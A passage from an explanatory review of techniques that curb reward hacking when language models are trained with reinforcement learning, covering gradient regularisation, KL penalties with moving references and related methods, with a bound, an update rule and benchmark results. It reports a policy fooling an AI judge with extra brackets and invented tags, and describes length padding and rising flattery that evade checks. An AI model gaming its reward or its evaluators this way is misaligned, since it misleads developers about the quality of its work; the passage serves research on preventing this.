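That paper proposes *gradient regularisation*, which steers training towards flat optima rather than penalising distance from the starting policy. At a flat optimum, small changes to the policy's parameters barely change its reward. The researchers argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks. For example, an AI judge might give a wrong answer a high score only when the answer has one particular format.

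Their argument has three steps. Penalising large gradients favours flat optima. At a flat optimum, similar responses tend to get similar scores. And if true quality changes only gradually between similar responses, then a sudden jump in the score must be an error. The last step gives a lower bound on the reward model's extra loss, meaning its loss on the current policy's responses beyond that of a perfect reward model:

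extra loss ≥ 2 × (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² × P

Here P is the probability that two of the policy's responses are within distance δ of each other but differ in score by more than K. L is the fastest rate at which true quality can change with distance, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). With K = 2 and Lδ = 0.5, the extra loss is at least 0.13 × P, so avoiding such pairs removes one source of error.

The argument assumes a policy whose outputs vary continuously, like the movements of a robot arm. Text is discrete, and changing one digit can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The bound also holds in only one direction, so a flat optimum can still be wrong. For example, if a reward model's score rises smoothly with length, padding a response raises the score without a sudden jump. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method might even encourage such exploits, though they didn't observe any.

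For each batch, the training code computes the gradient g₁ of the loss, which is the negative of the expected reward. It shifts the parameters by a small multiple ε of g₁ and computes a second gradient, g₂, on the same responses. It then restores the parameters and updates them with

g₁ + γ × (g₂ − g₁) / ε

The second term approximates half the derivative of the squared length of the gradient, so it steers the policy towards smaller gradients, and γ sets how strongly. In one mathematics experiment, the term lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

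The next table gives results for Qwen2.5 policies of different sizes. On AlpacaFarm, a learned reward model supplied the reward, and the figures are win rates against the reference answers. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and its figures are the percentage of test problems solved. For the GSM8K reward, a small AI judge with access to the correct answer awarded up to 2 points for correctness, and simple rules gave up to 3 more for formatting.

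| Method | AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, 3B | GSM8K, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularisation | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| KL penalty, moving reference | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 | – | – |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

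On GSM8K, the smaller policy without regularisation learnt to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented tags, and its gradients grew as the exploitation began. This fits the theory, although fast learning of any kind might also produce large gradients. The researchers did not tune the strength of either method on GSM8K, so a better KL coefficient might narrow the gap. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the preference data and judged the results, so the win rates can't reveal exploits of that model's own biases.

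Gradient regularisation had the highest win rate in two of the three repetitions with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, but moving the reference did better in the third, which had the most accurate reward model. On summarisation with Pythia 1B, moving the reference raised the win rate from 62.2% with an ordinary KL penalty to 78.1%. Gradient regularisation reached at most 58.4% on that task, in a set of single-run tests of its design. The runs may have differed in other settings, but there is no evidence in these figures that gradient regularisation beats an ordinary KL penalty on summarisation.

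### Using the approaches together

SignCert-PO failed with a very small KL penalty but helped at larger ones, so reweighting the updates did not remove the need for a limit on drift. That experiment leaves open whether gradient regularisation could replace the KL penalty, and whether penalties based on a trained detector also need a KL penalty to work. Ono and colleagues also report that their method can work alongside changes to the reward model.

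Beigi and colleagues' gate outperformed retraining the reward model on the same adversarial data. They did not establish whether using both would work better still, or whether several rounds of retraining, as in Adv-RM, would perform as well as the gate. A developer who uses both also needs to retrain the auditor, because it depends on the reward model's internal features, which change when the reward model is retrained.

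Moving the KL reference to a newer policy can preserve exploitation that a developer's check failed to catch. Suppose flattery has grown from 10% to 69% of responses because the check missed it. Once that policy becomes the reference, the KL penalty no longer pulls the share back towards 10%, and it works against any later correction that does. The developer should therefore audit the policy before each move, while the penalty still pulls towards the original behaviour.
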